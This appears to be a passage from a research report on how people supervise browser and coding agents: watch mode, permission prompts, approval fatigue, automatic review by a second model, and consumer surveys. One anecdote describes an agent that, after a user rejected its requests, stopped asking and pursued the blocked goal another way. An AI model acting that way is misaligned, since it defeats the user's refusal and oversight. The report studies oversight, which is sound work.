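Because of this difference, the driving evidence counts less against watch mode. A timer that wrongly interrupts a careful reader usually delays them by only a few seconds. A pause can do more harm in some cases, such as when the agent has cancelled an old flight but not yet booked the new one. A pause also cannot take back information the agent has already typed into a website.

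Pausing a computer-use agent causes little disruption, which also strengthens the case for confirmations. A moving car cannot use them because nobody can predict where a hazard will appear on the road, and the car cannot wait for an answer when one does.

### Warnings that people heed

A confirmation protects the user only if they read it, and research on browser warnings gives some idea of how often people respond to a prompt. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analyzed data on more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed people during everyday browsing. Some warned of a site suspected of phishing or spreading malware. Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser could not verify that it had a secure connection to the real site.

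| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing or malicious software | 10% | 25% |
| Unverified connection (SSL) | 33% | 70% |

People therefore turned back at 75% to 90% of the phishing and malware warnings, so users do not ignore every prompt. The browsers differed widely in how often users ignored SSL warnings, which suggests that design matters. Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings* also highlighted this gap. TechCentral.ie's *Study finds Internet users actually heed browser warnings* gives some possible reasons. Chrome users could dismiss the warning with one click, while Firefox users needed three. Firefox also showed a picture of a policeman and described the site as "untrusted".

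This was not a controlled experiment, so warning design may not account for the whole gap of 37 percentage points. Firefox and Chrome had different users, who may have visited different sites.

Confirmations will probably do worse than phishing warnings. A browser shows a phishing warning only when it detects something suspicious, and the warning describes the danger. An agent asks for confirmation before every payment, though nearly all of them are correct, and leaves the user to find any mistake. The user also asked for the payment and expects to approve it.

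Users have even less reason to pay attention to site permission requests. OpenAI's cloud browser asks by default before it opens each new site, so a user comparing prices at ten shops could have to answer ten requests in a row. Most shops are harmless, and the request gives the user little reason to suspect one that isn't. A user who is tired of answering may switch to "Always allow".

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated prompt. Akhawe and Felt's overall percentages cannot show whether a person pays less attention to their fortieth warning than to their first. They still advise designers to limit the number of warnings, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*.

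The Tesla study followed the same people through hundreds of prompts. After the first week, reminders lasted about half a second less on average, while drivers paid less attention to the road around the time of each one. They had become better at answering the reminder without giving the road the attention it was meant to prompt. Users could similarly approve payments faster because they have learned where the button is. Faster approval alone would not prove this, since an experienced user may also read a familiar screen faster.

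Together, these findings support confirmations that vary with the risk. If an agent is paying the usual electricity supplier about £90, one tap might be enough. If the bill is £400 or the account number has changed, the screen could show the old and new details side by side and require an extra step. An ordinary program can compare those details. The extra step would be rare enough to stand out, and the user would know what to check.

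### A long, mostly correct run on a banking site

Suppose a user asks an agent to download two years of bank statements, sort the spending into categories and cancel regular payments they no longer need. The agent works on the bank's website for 40 minutes and makes several hundred correct clicks. In the 35th minute, it cancels the home insurance payment instead of the gym payment. The user is in watch mode, and the agent fails to ask for confirmation.

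The older research leads to several predictions about this run. Some have a little support from experiments with agents, but none has been tested directly on a banking site.

| Prediction | Where it comes from | Evidence with AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention falls during the first half hour, but only modestly | Clock Test and later vigilance experiments | Untested over the course of a browser run |
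| A user who is also doing something else is more likely to miss the cancellation | Flight simulator | People supervising three tasks at once missed many errors, but no group supervised only one |
| A user who has seen many correct runs is less likely to catch it | Flight simulator and research on rare signals | Weak support from the coding experiment, where people caught fewer defects after a correct task |
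| The user learns to prevent pauses without paying attention | Tesla drivers | Untested |
| A user who notices the wrong click often reacts too late | Takeover times in driving | Untested at the speed of current agents |
| A rare confirmation that names the insurer prevents more harm than watching | Browser warnings | No direct comparison |

The prediction about other tasks is probably the most likely to hold, because it fits both the flight simulator results and the behaviour of real drivers. The size of the effect is much less certain, because people looking at their own money may care more than participants watching a simulated gauge, and they know which payments matter to them.

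If users do learn to satisfy the timer, watch mode will appear to work while protecting them less and less. A company that runs watch mode could look for this in its records by checking whether users' mouse movements increasingly cluster in the last few seconds before the agent is due to pause.

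## What users report and do outside the laboratory

No company appears to have published data on how watch mode is used, such as how often the agent paused or what users did next. The largest body of usage data comes from two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It covers what people did in real work rather than what they remember or intend. But most of the users are programmers, and the companies chose which figures to release.

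### Approvals and interruptions in coding tools

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the requests, because nearly all of the requests may deserve approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user to ask for approval. A second model reviewed those 720 instead, approving 713 and rejecting seven. If it was right every time, a perfectly careful user would have approved 99% of the requests, almost the same as a user who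 approved them all without reading. Tests with planted errors are more informative. In one that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts.

People may look more closely at a plan than at a payment confirmation because a plan gives them a real choice, such as which approach to take, while a confirmation usually offers only yes or no.

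Many programmers turn off permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run nearly any program it writes. Requesting permission too often can therefore leave people less protected than requesting it rarely.

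*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports of agents damaging files. Inadequate human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but authorizes whatever code the file contains. Because the study covers only cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

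Anthropic has some evidence that automatic review works better than human review. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in "auto mode", where a model checks each action. The comparison is weakened by the fact that users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

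### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default.

| | New users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% | About 9% |

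According to Anthropic, beginners control Claude by approving each step, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, some people who stop approving actions still monitor the agent, even though no rule requires it.

There are other explanations. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may do more in each turn, which gives the user more to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusually engaged from the start, since those who disliked the tool have left. And most interruptions have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

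The typical Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, so watching one took much less patience than watching a browser errand of 5 to 30 minutes. People are also giving coding agents work that would be impractical to watch. The Next Web, citing an OpenAI paper, reports that Codex requests for tasks estimated at eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The number of active users rose fivefold, so if the first figure counts all such requests, the average user made about twice as many.

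Claude also stopped by itself, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. About 12% of these stops were to request missing credentials or access, the coding equivalent of a login takeover, and 11% were to get approval, the equivalent of a confirmation.

### From coding tools to browsers

It is unclear how far these findings apply to someone paying an electricity bill. Anthropic warns that its findings from Claude Code may not generalize to other products. Payments may be easier to check than shell commands. But programmers often work in a restricted environment and keep earlier versions of their files, which makes an agent's mistakes easier to contain and undo than an email sent in error.

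Anthropic has nevertheless used the same approach for consumers. The auto mode in its browser agent uses the mechanism from Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps. It gave security test results for the browser agent but no figures on how often browser users approve, reject or interrupt the agent's actions.

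The public usage figures for a browser agent with watch mode only show how many people used it. The Information reported that ChatGPT agent peaked at four million weekly users among paying subscribers, about 11% of them, and fell below one million within a few months. The publication's source said people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also cites problems with speed, reliability and security, but neither explanation mentions watch mode.

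Codex, which has no watch mode, had roughly eight million weekly users by mid-July 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), and more than a million of them used it for work outside software. This shows that many people want agents they can leave alone, but watch mode may not be why they chose Codex over ChatGPT agent, since Codex also had better models and a clearer purpose.

### What software practitioners say about their own attention

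Surveys can cover things that usage records leave out, such as why someone approved a request, but they depend on people judging their own behaviour accurately. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions.

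Their other answers are less reassuring:

| Statement about permission requests | Share who chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve them by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

These percentages correspond to about 75 people who said they paid close attention and 51 who said they read requests carefully, so at least 24 claimed close attention but not careful reading. Some may have meant that they check the part they consider risky, since about a third said they look at the named file and a quarter at the command or title.

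The interviewees described how their attention faded. One worried about permissions at first, but the requests were similar each time and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third, with three hours to deliver a project, said they would read nothing and test the result later. Interviewees also supervised the agent less as it proved reliable, and 31.8% of survey respondents reported the same.

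Respondents' claims that they watch closely are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's test, in which people missed more than four out of five dangerous commands. The test involved different people, so it doesn't prove that any particular respondent was wrong. The testers had no project of their own at stake, and Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views on permissions. But the gap is large, and it is consistent with the coding experiment described earlier, where participants were usually confident about defects they had missed. Someone who sincerely says they always check an agent's payments may still miss a wrong amount.

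People seem to focus their attention sensibly. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. This fits the earlier case for rare, specific confirmations. Salerno and colleagues warn companies not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have been tired or in a hurry. On that view, ten approved payments to the electricity supplier don't give an agent permission to make an eleventh.

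One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, then noticed that it had stopped asking and carried on by another route. Similarly, an agent forbidden to email a bank statement could upload it and share a link. A user who clicks "reject" needs to know whether this blocks only the proposed action or every way of getting the same result.

### Planning, watching and reviewing

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 experienced developers to describe how they oversee coding agents. The researchers held the interviews in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at their own company. So the study shows which practices exist among skilled, heavy users, not how common they are. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

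- **Setting limits in advance**, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.
- **Planning with the agent**, by agreeing on an approach and splitting a large job into small pieces.
- **Watching it work**, by following its logs or explanations and stopping it if necessary.
- **Reviewing the result**, by reading the changes and running tests.

Watching the agent work was the rarest form of oversight. Most of the developers never made a point of following the agent's reasoning, and the few who looked did so briefly. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as a run that was taking too long. Stepping in often didn't help much. One developer found that an agent rarely recovered after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

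Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers could skip watching because they had done so much planning. An agent with a small, well-defined piece of work finishes quickly, and the developer can check the result before assigning the next piece. A consumer can copy part of this by splitting a task in two. For example, the user can ask an agent to find the electricity bill and report the supplier, amount and due date, then check those details before asking it to pay. This lets the user catch mistakes without watching the search.

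Developers discussed reviewing the result more than any other form of oversight. It suits code better than payments, because a developer can test code before anyone uses it. They also took shortcuts, such as treating a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. This need not conflict with the previous paragraph, because someone can step in after only an occasional glance. In the same survey, 52.3% said they checked the result at the end, and 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, and many people probably do all of these at different times.

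### What consumers would let an agent do

The best consumer survey here is *AI Consumer Research*, commissioned by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA. It covered 5,026 people with everyday bank accounts in April 2026. Each respondent read about three increasingly independent versions of an AI system for one area of personal finance. The table shows the share who said they would definitely or probably use each version.

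| What the AI does | All consumers | People who have used AI | Consumers asked about moving money between accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives advice only | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Acts, but asks permission each time | 30% | 40% | 21% |
| Acts alone within limits set in advance | 20% | 28% | 16% |

More people accept the AI when it asks permission each time, but most still do not. Over half of consumers said they would not use even the version that only gave advice. For moving money, asking permission made a difference of only five percentage points. Respondents always saw the versions in the same order, so some may have judged the last one more harshly because it looked extreme next to the others.

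The reasons people gave also changed with how independently the agent acted. Saving time mattered most to people's willingness to use the first two versions, but ranked only seventh out of eight for the version that acts alone. For that version, feeling less stressed about money and making fewer mistakes mattered most, which suggests that people who hand over a task completely want reassurance more than speed.

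Only 13% of consumers would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data. Among the 769 survey respondents who had already used AI for a personal finance task, 14% had given it ongoing access to data, accounts or software. They made up about 2% of everyone surveyed.

In a global survey by EY (2026), a much higher share of people, 11%, said they let AI manage their finances and do banking tasks without intervention. The survey also found that 9% had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi, which seems too high for the world's population. Respondents may have counted ordinary automation as AI, or the sample may have overrepresented keen users of technology. EY also advises companies on AI, which is another reason to treat its survey with some caution.

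Several sources find that people hesitate to let an agent handle their money. An Accenture survey, reported by Chain Store Age, found that 32% of consumers would let an agent choose what to buy within set limits if they made the payment themselves, but only 9% would let it complete the purchase. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* finds that some people are happy for an agent to fill a shopping cart, but most don't want it to pay. In a Deloitte survey of bank customers, 83% said they would feel anxious about an agent acting on their finances without their approval. The rules that return payments to the user therefore match what consumers say they want.

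However, users who want an agent to ask for approval may not check what they approve. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which most participants chose to be asked about money, outgoing messages and deletions, yet a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

Consumers may also expect more protection than they have. Forrester reports that they expect the AI platform to be held responsible when an agent makes a purchasing mistake, but Google and Anthropic tell users that they are responsible themselves. In the FCA survey, only 40% of people knew they would have no formal way to complain if a general-purpose AI tool gave them bad investment advice.

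Evidence on email is much thinner, even though email was OpenAI's main example for watch mode. PYMNTS's *Everyday Planning and Shopping Lead Consumer Shift to AI Assistants* reports that about a quarter of consumers would let an agent help with writing and communication, and about a fifth would let one manage finances or banking. An agent can help with writing without opening a mailbox, however. Among the software practitioners, 58.9% said they would never let an agent access email or other personal information. Consumers may answer differently, because their errands often start in a mailbox, which a coding agent seldom needs.

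### Complaints about watching and requests for takeover

Reviews and forum posts can show that a problem exists and what it feels like, but not how many people have it. When OpenAI launched Operator, two early articles objected to the amount of supervision it required. Keegan, in *OpenAI's "Operator" is here to slowly take over your computer*, predicted that users would spend more time "babysitting" the agent than doing the task themselves. One of OpenAI's demonstrations took 152 steps to complete a grammar quiz. The other article, in Futurism, said having to approve important actions undercut the idea of an agent working on the user's behalf. Both articles relied more on OpenAI's material and other people's experiences than on their own tests.

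Futurism also quoted a Reddit user who found Operator "simply too slow" and was annoyed that it "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to". *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) describes a similar problem in a study where 31 people tried Operator and another agent, Manus. Participants were generally impressed, but the agents lacked the awareness of their own limits needed to work with a person.

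In 2026, some users asked for login takeover back. In the OpenAI forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, people objected to losing ChatGPT agent because ChatGPT Work at first lacked the feature. One wrote that Work could open LinkedIn but couldn't continue when the site required a login. Another had signed in by hand in the cloud browser, but Work still wouldn't interact with the page.

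After OpenAI added sign-in to the cloud browser, the MacStories reviewer, John Voorhees, couldn't get the feature to work at all on his Mac. Some sites blocked the login, and at other times the browser prompted him to take over but the screen was frozen or the login panel never appeared. On his iPhone he was able to log in, and the agent then collected and analyzed the data he wanted. He called the collection and analysis "fantastic" but the login "still too frustrating".

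These people disliked sitting idle while an agent worked and having tasks stop for good at a login page. A working takeover avoids both problems, because the user spends perhaps half a minute logging in and the agent does the rest. Voorhees complained about failed takeovers but did not complain about having to take over.

The forum users wanted takeover mainly so that the agent could finish the task. One had previously given ChatGPT agent a test account's username and password in the instructions, so no takeover was needed. A password manager that signs the agent in would probably satisfy users like this just as well, so their requests are poor evidence that people value takeover as a protection.
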